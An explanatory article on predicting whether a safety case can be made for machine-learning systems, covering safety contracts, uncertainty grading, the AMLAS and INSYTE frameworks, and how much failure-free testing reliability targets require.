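# Predicting whether a safety case can be made for a machine-learning application, and ranking applications by assurability

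## What is a safety case, and why ask before building whether one can be made?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). Whoever wants to operate the system has to make this argument in writing.

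Machine learning makes that explanation harder to write. A conventional program follows rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can check. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from example data, so there is usually no full statement of what it ought to do, and an inspector can learn very little about what it will do by reading its millions of numerical weights. A team can spend years collecting data, training and testing before it finds out whether it can make a convincing case. It would help to predict this earlier, from the task, the environment, the available data and the state of the art. Such a prediction is a judgement of the application's assurability, which is how far a convincing safety case can be made for it, at a stated safety target, with the methods available at the time.

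### Claim, argument and evidence

A driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse, for example, must stop for people. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which marks any person it detects, and the vehicle brakes. The top claim of its safety case might read: in this hall, at no more than 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle does not run into anyone.

The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true: the network detects any person in the vehicle's path within six metres, the brakes stop a fully loaded vehicle within two metres of a detection, and the vehicle stops by itself if the camera fails. The case then supports these claims with evidence, such as the network's results on several thousand images from the hall, brake tests on the actual floor, and a trial in which somebody unplugs the camera. It also states its assumptions, for instance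 that the lights stay on and that visitors stay out. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) restates two conditions that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sets for a valid argument: evidence must support every claim, and that evidence must rest on factual, objective data. The brakes meet both conditions fairly easily. The network's test results are factual, but it is harder to show that they support the claim, because they cover several thousand images and the claim covers any person who ever steps in front of the vehicle.

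### The safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the network's obligation as a contract. For every input that meets the assumptions A, the model's output must meet the guarantee G. In symbols:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, i is one of them, and M(i) is the model's output for i. In the warehouse, A(i) holds when the image comes from the hall, with the lights on and the lens clean. G holds when the output marks the correct position of every person within six metres.

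Writing G down takes work. Burton's example is the requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road. To specify it, somebody has to decide which characteristics define a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the model is no longer required to detect one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

No realistic model meets the contract for every input, and nobody could check every input anyway. Practice therefore uses a weaker form:

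P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

Take all the inputs that meet the assumptions, and weight each by how often it turns up in operation. The share for which the output meets the guarantee must reach AC, the acceptance criterion. An AC of 0.999 allows one failure in a thousand. (Engineers more often state the same criterion the other way round, as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, which is 1 − AC.)

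The weighting is the main difficulty. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise how often each input occurs in something as complex as automated driving. A team can instead measure λ, the number of failures in a test set divided by the number of tests, and check that 1 − λ exceeds AC, but this calculation counts every test equally.

Suppose the warehouse team tests the network on 10,000 images of people, ten of which show someone crouching, and it misses five of the crouching people and nobody else. Then λ is 0.0005, half of what an AC of 0.999 allows, so the vehicle passes. If the vehicle then moves to a hall where staff pick goods from floor level, one encounter in a hundred might involve somebody crouching. If the network still misses half of them, it fails in five encounters per thousand, which is five times what the criterion allows, even though the network hasn't changed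 and every test result was correct.

### Danger without a fault

Nothing in that warehouse has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for this kind of danger in road vehicles, ISO 21448. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with vehicles that are hazardous even when they do what their makers built them to do, while an older series, ISO 26262, deals with software bugs and failing hardware. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings and that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms, from simple driver assistance up to full automation. It excludes airbags and stability control because well-trusted ways of testing them exist, so it already sorts functions crudely by assurability. ISO lists the current edition as due for revision.

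Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this standard. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. ISO (2022) calls it the operational design domain and includes place, time, environment, and the vehicle's own speed and computing capabilities. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that exposes a weakness in the system and can lead to harm. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The weakness is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances around that particular sign.

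The weakness can be of two kinds. A specification insufficiency means that the specification does not fully describe safe behaviour or the situations the system will meet. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency means that the built system falls short of its specification, for example because a sensor's range is too short.

Machine learning makes them harder to tell apart, because the training data partly specifies what the system should do. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) therefore treats a gap in the data as a form of specification insufficiency. If the warehouse images rarely show anyone crouching, a bigger network trained on the same images may still miss people who crouch.

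The distinction between performance and specification insufficiencies matters for forecasting a safety case. A team can measure many performance insufficiencies during development. But Burton and Herd think that before deployment, the team may only be able to argue qualitatively that there are no specification insufficiencies, and that accident rates in service can provide indirect measurements later.

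ISO also leaves the acceptance criterion fairly open. It can be a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, or a comparison. For example, an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system may be tolerable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

### Assurance uncertainty

A vehicle may be safe even if no one can show that it is. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. In terms of the contract, it means not knowing how far the measured failure rate is from the rate in operation.

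Burton and Herd grade uncertainty on a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow, which fits the warehouse fairly well. The lowest level is chance, the scatter in any series of encounters. The second is the statistical confidence interval around the measured rate of 0.0005. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, for example whether the images cover the way people move in the hall. The highest concerns knowledge of the structure behind the outcomes, that is, what counts as a person and what makes this network miss one.

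More tests of the same sort narrow the confidence interval but do little to reduce uncertainty at the two upper levels, where assessment relies increasingly on judgement rather than numbers. Burton and Herd would call an argument highly confident only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, meaning there is enough information for a precise judgement. The grade can also get worse over time, because new racking, new uniforms or a new shift pattern may invalidate an assumption that was true when somebody signed the case.

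### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out a procedure for building such a case. The procedure has six stages: set the scope, write the safety requirements for the model, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that stage's part of the argument.

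Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must obey stop signs. This becomes a requirement that the detector find a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The team then has to translate these figures into a score that can be computed from images, and justify the translation.

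AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it takes the system's risk target as given. It sets out how to make a safety case but does not predict whether the case will succeed. The team verifies the model on data kept apart from development only at the fifth stage, after it has paid for the data and the training. If the results are bad, the team may have to return to any earlier stage, including the requirements.

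### What a forecast might mean

Asking whether a safety case "can be made" may be asking any of three things, and one machine can get different answers.

One question is whether the evidence could exist. For the warehouse it probably could, because the hall is closed and the operator could record every encounter between vehicle and person for a year and count how many involve somebody crouching. Nobody can complete such a count for public roads, and Burton concludes that any failure rate for a system of that complexity will always be an approximation. Evidence is also unobtainable when people cannot say what safe behaviour would be, because tests then have no pass criterion.

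The evidence for a safety case may also cost more than a developer can afford. Burton notes that the lower the target failure rate, the more exact the estimate has to be, so a stricter target needs more or better evidence. Mathematical proof is not a dependable way to avoid this expense. Formal verification can guarantee that small changes to an input leave a network's output unchanged, but Paterson and colleagues report that the techniques do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications. Whether the expense is manageable also depends on the company, since a large warehouse chain can absorb the cost of a year of recordings that could put a start-up out of business.

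Finally, a reviewer has to accept the result. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general AI models, argues that whoever decides on deployment needs to know how much confidence to place in the claim and where the main remaining doubts lie. The same applies to a pallet carrier. Yet in 2023 Burton and Herd found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a model in a safety-critical setting, so two competent assessors could read the same file and disagree. Formulas that compute an overall confidence score do not resolve such disagreements, because their inputs are partly subjective. Predicting acceptance means predicting how an institution will judge the case, and a new standard could change that judgment even if the vehicle stays the same.

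If a developer can't make a safety case because the evidence is too expensive, more money can solve the problem. But if the evidence cannot exist, more money won't help, and the developer has to change the application or wait for better methods.

### Assurability and risk

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Assurability concerns what people can show about an application's safety, and a riskier application is not necessarily harder to assure.

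The difficulty of making a safety case for an application depends on more than how much harm the application could do. A light delivery robot that crosses city pavements at walking pace will rarely do worse than bruise someone, but it is hard to argue that it behaves safely because it meets children, dogs, wheelchairs, building sites and people who tease it. An error in a car's chassis control at speed could kill. Yet in 2021 Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues described a safety case for such a function in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, using a type of model they chose partly because people can inspect how it works. Burton and Herd later called that case convincing and attributed this to the function's simplicity and the choice of model.

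The two are still related, because severe harm normally brings a stricter acceptance criterion, which is harder to meet and to demonstrate. A statement about assurability therefore needs a stated target. A safety case for the warehouse vehicle might be easy to make if the target is one failure in a thousand encounters but hopeless if it is one in a hundred million, even if nothing in the hall changes.

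### Who wants the forecast

Developers have the most direct interest in a forecast of whether a safety case can be made. Burton expects that for many applications no sufficient argument will be possible unless the developer narrows what the system has to do, by cutting the range of situations it must handle or accepting that it will sometimes be unavailable. Making these changes during design is far cheaper than making them after two years of training. Some industries already ask for a preliminary safety case before construction for much the same reason. Regulators could use the forecast to decide which applications need closer scrutiny or are not ready for approval. Public and private funders could use it to judge whether a project is held back by a lack of money or by the lack of a method for showing that the system is safe.

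The research does not yet provide a way to measure assurability. In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) ask whether, if task, environment, data and model each vary in complexity along a continuum, people can better judge what level of safety a particular function can reach. In their longer paper of the same year, they roughly sort applications by where the uncertainty lies. But they leave to future work the criteria for comparing tasks and the question of how far a strategy that succeeded in one domain will carry over to another.

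## Which features of the task, environment and system are said to predict the outcome?

Two vehicles can move the same pallets through the same warehouse and still need very different safety cases. In *Three Reasons Why*, Fang and Johnson (2019) compare the automated guided vehicle, which has existed for more than thirty years, with a newer self-guided vehicle. The guided vehicle follows a planned path on a fixed map, stays apart from people and acts on programmed rules. The self-guided vehicle plans its own path, updates its map as the warehouse changes and moves among people.

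The two also differ in how they sense. A guided vehicle only has to detect something like a magnetic strip or a nearby object, and a sensor can do that directly:

Ŝ(X) + ε_s = S

S is the real state of the surroundings, X is the sensor, Ŝ(X) is the data it delivers and ε_s is its error. An engineer can test the sensor, find out what causes the error and put a bound on it. But no sensor responds directly to "a human". A camera delivers colour values, and a further processing step F has to turn these into a person:

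F( Q(Ŝ(X), ε_s) ) + ε_F = S

Here Q(Ŝ(X), ε_s) means sensor data accurate to within ε_s, and ε_F is the processing error. Engineers find it hard to write F by hand, so they use machine learning to approximate it. The learned F is sensitive to the training data, the accuracy of the sensor and the model's parameters. The team therefore can't break down the requirement "do not hit anyone" into requirements on the camera, although it could do this for the proximity sensor.

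People who work beside guided vehicles learn to keep off the marked paths. That habit no longer protects them when the replacement vehicle chooses its own route, and Fang and Johnson want designers to build that protection into the new vehicle. The complexity of an environment thus depends partly on the machine in it, which is a problem for any checklist that scores the two separately.

### Three sources of uncertainty

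*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* generalizes contrasts like this one into a scheme with three sources of uncertainty. Burton and Herd adapted the scheme from a classification that B. E. Lovell made in 1995 for human decisions.

Some uncertainty comes from the environment and the task. City traffic, for example, is unpredictable, and people don't manage to write down everything they intend a system to do. Burton and Herd call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the semantic gap. It widens as the environment and the system become more complex, and as decisions pass from a person to a machine that lacks the person's understanding of context. Uncertainty also comes from the data, which may be inaccurate, wrongly labelled or incomplete. The rest comes from the model, whose architecture and number of parameters can make its behaviour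 hard to predict.

All of these feed assurance uncertainty. At each of Dow's four levels (chance, statistical confidence, completeness of the evidence, knowledge of the underlying structure), Burton and Herd also grade how severe the uncertainty is, on a scale by Bradley and Drechsler:

- Certainty is full knowledge of the real system.
- Mild uncertainty leaves enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability.
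- Severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise judgement.
- Ignorance allows none.

The levels depend on each other. For a probability to be measurable, Dow requires that somebody know the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. Without that knowledge, even a failure rate with a confidence interval means little. One could also doubt one's knowledge of the structure, then doubt that doubt, and so on without end, but Burton and Herd stop at four levels. Their practical aim is that whoever approves the system should decide under known odds.

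### The weak points of a pedestrian detector

Burton and Herd try the scheme on a safety case for a deep neural network that recognises pedestrians. At each claim they can examine whether the stated context is right, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the conclusion follows. They find five weak points:

| Claim | Weak point | Uncertainty | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has defined the possible inputs well enough | Nobody has a complete account of what a pedestrian is | Severe, possibly ignorance (level 4) | Detect every obstacle, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting evidence in service |
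| The safety requirements are complete and consistent | The measured properties may miss the shortcomings that cause harm | Level 3 | Systematic safety analysis based on measured performance |
| A monitor catches unfamiliar inputs (context) | Nobody can say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar | As for the first claim, plus a network that people cannot interpret | As for the first claim |
| A monitor catches unfamiliar inputs (evidence) | Unfamiliar inputs are rare and ill-defined, so it is hard to measure how well the monitor works | Levels 3 and 4 | Dedicated tests, including synthetic data |
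| A monitor catches unfamiliar inputs (inference) | It is unclear how much such inputs add to the failure rate | Severe | Safety analysis and targeted experiments |

Three of the five rows concern the same runtime monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. A team that can't define a pedestrian might add this monitor for that reason. But designers need to know what familiar pedestrians include before they can build a monitor that recognises an unfamiliar one, so the gap in the first row recurs in the third. A forecaster who counted the rows as five separate weaknesses would count that gap more than once.

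The remedy in the first row is good because a car that brakes for any solid object needs no definition of a pedestrian. The street is as complicated as before, but the task is simpler and the fourth-level problem is smaller. A drawback is that the car may also brake for a cardboard box. A forecast of assurability therefore applies to a particular requirement rather than to "pedestrian detection" in general.

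Burton and Herd assigned these grades by judgement, as an illustration, and did not compare them with reviewers' responses to a real case. Still, their table goes further than some earlier work. In 2019, Fang and Johnson complained that a published argument that Burton co-wrote included the goal of robustness to changes in the environment without a clear way to collect evidence for it. In the 2023 table, Burton and Herd propose tests for a closely related claim and acknowledge that the resulting evidence would be weak.

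### Sorting applications by what people understand

Burton and Herd say that whether anyone can make reliable safety claims about a class of system depends on how well people understand the environment and task, and how well they understand the system's behaviour.

If the environment and task are highly uncertain but the team understands the system well, a safety case that the team keeps developing and re-evaluating may "eventually" inspire enough confidence. A convincing case might also be possible if the system is a deep network that people cannot interpret but the task is well defined and fairly simple. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, a convincing case for an acceptably low risk is "not conceivable" with current methods and technologies.

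They do not discuss the easiest combination, in which people understand everything fairly well. The chassis-control case they called convincing seems to be an example, since its developers could determine the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty.

Burton and Herd reasonably describe these conclusions as unsurprising. The useful one is that understanding one part of the problem well can make up for understanding another poorly. A developer with an opaque model should therefore simplify the task, and one who can't simplify the task should choose a model whose behaviour people can follow.

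The sorting has gaps, though, as a forecast made before construction. The first kind of system can be assured only "eventually", because confidence in it comes partly from watching it in operation. The developer would have to get permission to run it, under restrictions, before the case was complete. The sorting also has no separate category for data, one of the three original sources of uncertainty. A model that looks for a rare disease could have a clear task and an interpretable design and still fail because there are too few patients to test it on. Burton and Herd elsewhere count missing data as a gap in the specification, but then a "well-specified task" can no longer be recognised from its description alone. They set no threshold between high and low uncertainty.

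### Can anyone measure complexity before building?

Burton and Herd say that the confidence a team can reach depends on the "actual (rather than perceived or assumed)" complexity of the environment, system and task. Before building the system, a team has to rely mostly on perceived complexity.

An environment can be much more complex than it looks. The warehouse hall looked simple until the vehicle moved to a place where people crouch to pick goods. A team can list the triggering conditions it knows, but a short list may mean either that the environment is simple or that nobody has searched thoroughly. Showing that an environment is simple is therefore harder than showing that it is complex, which a team can do by adding to the list. A team has the best chance of showing simplicity at a closed site, where the operator decides what comes in.

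In learning theory, a task's sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to solve it reliably. Burton and Herd explain that this number depends on the model's VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns that type of model can fit and grows with the number of weights. Sample complexity therefore describes the task and the chosen model together. A real network's VC dimension is hard to measure, and the theory assumes that examples are independent and that operation resembles training, which is often untrue in practice.

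Burton and Herd propose no measure of the environment's complexity and leave a better definition to future research.

AI-SIL, a proposed scheme for setting the safety requirements of AI components, grades the complexity of a component's input by its entropy, or roughly how unpredictable it is, and the complexity of its output by how non-deterministic it is. Entropy is attractive because people can estimate it from recordings. But if it were computed from raw camera images, heavy rain would raise it enormously, while a child half hidden behind a parked van would barely change it. This is because, in Burton and Herd's account, a pedestrian is an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of pixel values, and the danger lies at the level of pedestrians.

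### From "not conceivable" to "may suffice"

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are more hopeful. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, they say that current methods, taken together, may be enough for today's automated driving. Burton is an author of both papers, which were written less than three years apart, so the difference must reflect some change in that time rather than a dispute between rival schools.

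New methods could explain the change from an inconceivable case to a feasible one. The 2023 verdict applied only to the methods of its time, and the later paper draws on current research to identify extensions to conventional safety assurance. But the paper says only that the extensions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps if developers combine them in one framework. An improvement that limited would hardly make an inconceivable case feasible.

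The standard of proof may also have changed. In 2023, an argument deserved high confidence only if uncertainty was mild at all four of Dow's levels. The later paper finds that gaps remain before AI-based systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. If methods that leave these gaps are still enough for today's automated driving, the standard must be lower than parity with conventional systems.

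Alternatively, today's driverless services may be a different application from the one being classified, because they operate only in chosen areas. The 2023 paper asks whether convincing arguments are realistic for automated driving, mobile logistics robots and medical devices, but it does not call automated driving a hopeless case. It recommends that developers restrict the conditions of use and lift the restrictions as evidence accumulates. A service restricted to chosen areas may have left the worst group, even if driving anywhere in any weather is still in it.

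A change in what is being classified seems the most likely explanation, probably along with some change in the standard. The two papers would then not contradict each other, but the sorting becomes less useful for prediction. Whenever a supposedly inconceivable case succeeds, one can reply that the environment was less uncertain than it seemed. To test the sorting, somebody would have to assign applications to groups before the outcome is known, using rules that a second person could apply and get the same answer.

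### INSYTE

Burton and colleagues suggest that an existing framework could supply qualitative criteria of assurability. The framework, described in *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), classifies anything from a rule-based program to an AI agent on eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. A system's levels form a pattern on an eight-axis chart, with 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) possible patterns. Burton is also one of the paper's sixteen authors, who drew the dimensions from earlier classifications of autonomy and from 25 demonstration projects in fields such as mining, healthcare and shipping.

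One worked example is SCANNER, a four-wheeled robot that inspects solar farms for dirty or faulty panels, weeds and corrosion. It has four versions. SCANNER 1 follows a list of waypoints in a fixed order while people monitor it remotely. SCANNER 2 receives the waypoints as an unordered network and plans a route that covers every connection. SCANNER 3 does the same without live supervision and can call for help in an emergency. SCANNER 4 receives only the outline of an area and decides how to inspect it.

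| Dimension | What a high level means | SCANNER 1 | SCANNER 2 | SCANNER 3 | SCANNER 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Designers supply goals, with few explicit rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Adaptiveness | The system copes with many kinds of change, even unforeseen ones | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth of functionality | It performs many types of task | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Depth of functionality | Its tasks have many complex steps | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
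| Environmental diversity | Many kinds of things interact around it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, quickly or greatly | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | It works without human help | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Independence from oversight | People examine its records only after something goes wrong | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

SCANNER 1 scores 1 for underspecification because programmed rules handle its route and collision avoidance, and only the panel inspection is learned from labelled images. SCANNER 4 scores 5 because it starts from a high-level objective and plans with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For oversight, people regularly monitor the first two versions, review SCANNER 3 after every mission, and look at SCANNER 4's data only when a mission has failed.

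The chart also shows SCANNER 4 as the hardest to assure, as most engineers would guess. Unlike the 2023 sorting, it shows where the difficulty grew. SCANNER 2 and SCANNER 3 have the same scores for surroundings and functions, and the biggest change is that SCANNER 3 runs with nobody watching.

### Do the scores hold up?

Some published levels are hard to reproduce from their definitions. For example, SCANNER 2 and SCANNER 3 have identical written justifications for underspecification, but one is rated 2 and the other 3.

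A second, more troubling example is CLARA, an assistant that telephones patients, for instance to check for complications after surgery. CLARA 2 runs on a single large language model with minimal rules. CLARA 3 puts language models inside a framework of explicit rules, which its designers chose so that people could verify the well-specified parts. CLARA 3 scores 3 on underspecification and CLARA 2 scores 2, although one would expect CLARA 3 to score lower. Anyone who used that dimension to forecast assurability would therefore prefer CLARA 2, the version that is harder to verify.

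Comparisons between industries are also odd. In SCANNER 2, the solar farm scores 5 for environmental dynamism because people, robots and wildlife move around it and the light changes. In the driving examples of Porter and colleagues, overtaking on a highway scores 4 and a busy urban intersection scores 5. Few people would agree that a solar farm changes as much as a busy intersection and more than a highway, although INSYTE is presented as standardised across sectors.

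Part of the trouble may be a rule that the two environmental dimensions cover only what the system can perceive or detect. A robot with poor sensors could then be rated as having a simpler environment than a robot with good sensors in the same field. The rule is reasonable for describing a system's abilities but backwards for a safety case, because an obstacle that the sensors miss is the kind of triggering condition that injures people.

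The driving examples also show that the dimensions move together:

| Driving function | Design, functionality and environment (six dimensions) | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated emergency braking | 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Highway overtaking | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Traffic intersections | 3 to 5 | 1 | 0 |

The six dimensions in the second column rise almost together, so they may provide much less than six separate pieces of information. The authors made up these three examples for illustration, but the pattern is plausible because a system that handles more varied surroundings usually needs more functions, more steps and more learning.

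The two independence scores fall as the task gets harder. The intersection function scores 0 for oversight because it is at an early stage or under close test control, and people must monitor it continuously for safety. Using that 0 to predict whether a safety case will succeed would be partly circular, because the score already reflects that nobody has shown the function to be safe without monitoring.

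Human supervision can make a safety case easier, but how much it helps depends on the other dimensions. Porter and colleagues warn that even expert users are unlikely to be able to check a system with great functional depth in real time. Underspecification can make a safety case harder or easier. Explicit rules are easier to inspect, but one person who tried the framework warned that a rigidly specified system could be dangerous in a very dynamic world.

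### What the evaluation tested

Porter and colleagues asked sixteen people who build, study or assure AI systems to try INSYTE, seven in a first round and nine in a second. Half worked in healthcare. Each participant classified a system with the online tool and then answered ten questions.

In the first round, 57% of participants found the process acceptably easy to apply. After the level descriptions were clarified and examples were added, all nine participants in the second round did. "Acceptable" included the answer "some effort". Eight of the nine found adaptiveness, breadth and depth acceptable to score, and all nine found the other five dimensions so. Fifteen of the sixteen participants thought the framework could be useful in their work, above all for communication between different groups of people.

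These results concern ease of use and expected usefulness. The paper does not report whether two people would give the same system the same levels, and it does not compare any pattern of levels with the outcome of a safety case. The University of York's *INSYTE* page describes the framework as a classification system that supports communication, safety engineering and assurance, and its developers never claimed that it could predict outcomes. The idea of using it to judge assurability came later and appears not to have been tested.

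One participant pointed out that adaptiveness is visible only after a system has met some uncertainty in operation, which matters a good deal for forecasting. Porter and colleagues reply that users should score the system as it is intended to operate. A high adaptiveness score given before the system is built therefore reflects only what its developers intend. The problem is smaller for environmental diversity, since a team can at least visit the site.

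### Rival lists and the missing target

Others have drawn up similar lists. The ALFUS framework, made for the US standards institute NIST in 2005, rates unmanned systems by mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator. In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed four dimensions for AI agents: autonomy, effect on the world, goal complexity and generality. Porter and colleagues object that this scheme ignores differences between physical environments.

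Lists from the safety profession are similar. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) groups its assurance objectives under headings that include experience, task and algorithm, which is close to Burton and Herd's data, task and model. A report published by the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026), separates the elements of an AI's design from those of the running system and from external influences on it, and proposes its own autonomy levels. The overlap suggests that these features matter to people who assure systems, but it doesn't show that the features predict anything, especially as ALFUS and the 2025 scheme for agents exist to describe systems.

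Neither INSYTE nor the 2023 sorting has an axis for the safety target. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the target can matter on railways, which assign each function a safety integrity level with a maximum tolerable rate of hazards per hour. On the Copenhagen Metro, door management is at level 3, while speed control and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, are at level 4, the strictest. Level 4 allows about one failure in 100,000 years. The typical target for AI models is 80–99% accuracy, and the paper gives this shortfall as a reason railways do not currently use AI for such functions.

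Accuracy counts errors per decision, while a hazard rate counts dangerous failures per hour, but a generous conversion allows a rough comparison. If a level 4 function makes only one decision an hour, with 99% accuracy, and every error is dangerous, it fails once in 100 hours on average. The target is one failure in roughly 880 million hours, so the function misses it by a factor of almost nine million, however simple the task and however tidy the track. AI-SIL does combine its complexity grades with the integrity level that the function already has, so its users would at least have to look up the target before making a judgement.

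## Can the amount of test evidence needed be calculated in advance?

Before collecting any data or choosing a model, a team can set a maximum failure rate and calculate how many tests the system would have to pass without a failure. This safety target is the only feature of an application that lets the team calculate such a number directly.

### The failure-free testing rule

Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability p, and the result of one test has no influence on the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that wants to claim a failure probability below p has to worry about a system that is no better than p and passes by luck. To make the claim with confidence C, the team chooses n large enough that such luck has a probability of at most 1 − C:

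(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p. The system therefore has to pass roughly 3/p tests without a failure.

If the warehouse vehicle meets 200 people a day, the rule gives these figures:

| Target | Failure-free evidence at 95% confidence | Time for one machine |
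|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters | 15 days |
| 1 failure in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters (exactly 29,956) | 150 days |
| 1 failure in 100 million encounters | 300 million encounters | 4,100 years |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research organisation RAND, is the usual reference for driving. In 2013, human drivers in the US had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By RAND's method, an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show that it is as safe. This distance is again 3/p.

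The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 such test series. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of tests by only about half, from 3/p to 4.6/p. A target ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. If one test fails, the team needs about 4.7/p tests in total for 95% confidence, and if two fail, about 6.3/p.

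### Ultra-high reliability

The last row of the table is a real requirement. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

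They then ask what an observer with no prior opinion may conclude from perfect operation. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. To show that a system will more likely than not survive the next billion hours, testers would first have to observe it running for a billion hours without failure.

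Modest claims need relatively little test evidence under the same formula. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 50 failure-free hours is 95%. Staged deployment can build on such short claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which each stage relies on a cautious bound for a limited period ahead, so that the risk stays small while the evidence grows.

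In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, seeing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

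Developers usually repair the faults they find, but extrapolating from the resulting improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this kind of extrapolation with bug records from six programs. For one program, the fitted curve reached the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Testing reveals frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

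Butler and Finelli did find that testing can be practical for systems that rarely receive input. Their flight computer handles ten inputs a second, and each input is a chance to fail. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. This matters for ranking machine-learning applications, because a model that reads a few stored scans a day has far fewer chances to fail per year than one that steers continuously, and a team can replay old scans quickly. But every test still needs a known right answer, and for scans that may mean paying an expert.

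Larger fleets also cover the distance sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. But putting 10,000 driverless cars on public roads is already a deployment. Kalra and Paddock call it impossible to show safety this way before release.

The reliability that people can demonstrate depends on the particular system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after about twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini complain that even sympathetic readers wrongly credit them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends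 probabilistic testing at its strictest integrity level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Prior knowledge in place of miles

A team usually knows something relevant before testing starts, and Bayesian statistics lets it include that knowledge in the calculation. But the method normally needs a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Few people can justify one, and with little or no failure data, the result depends heavily on the distribution they make up.

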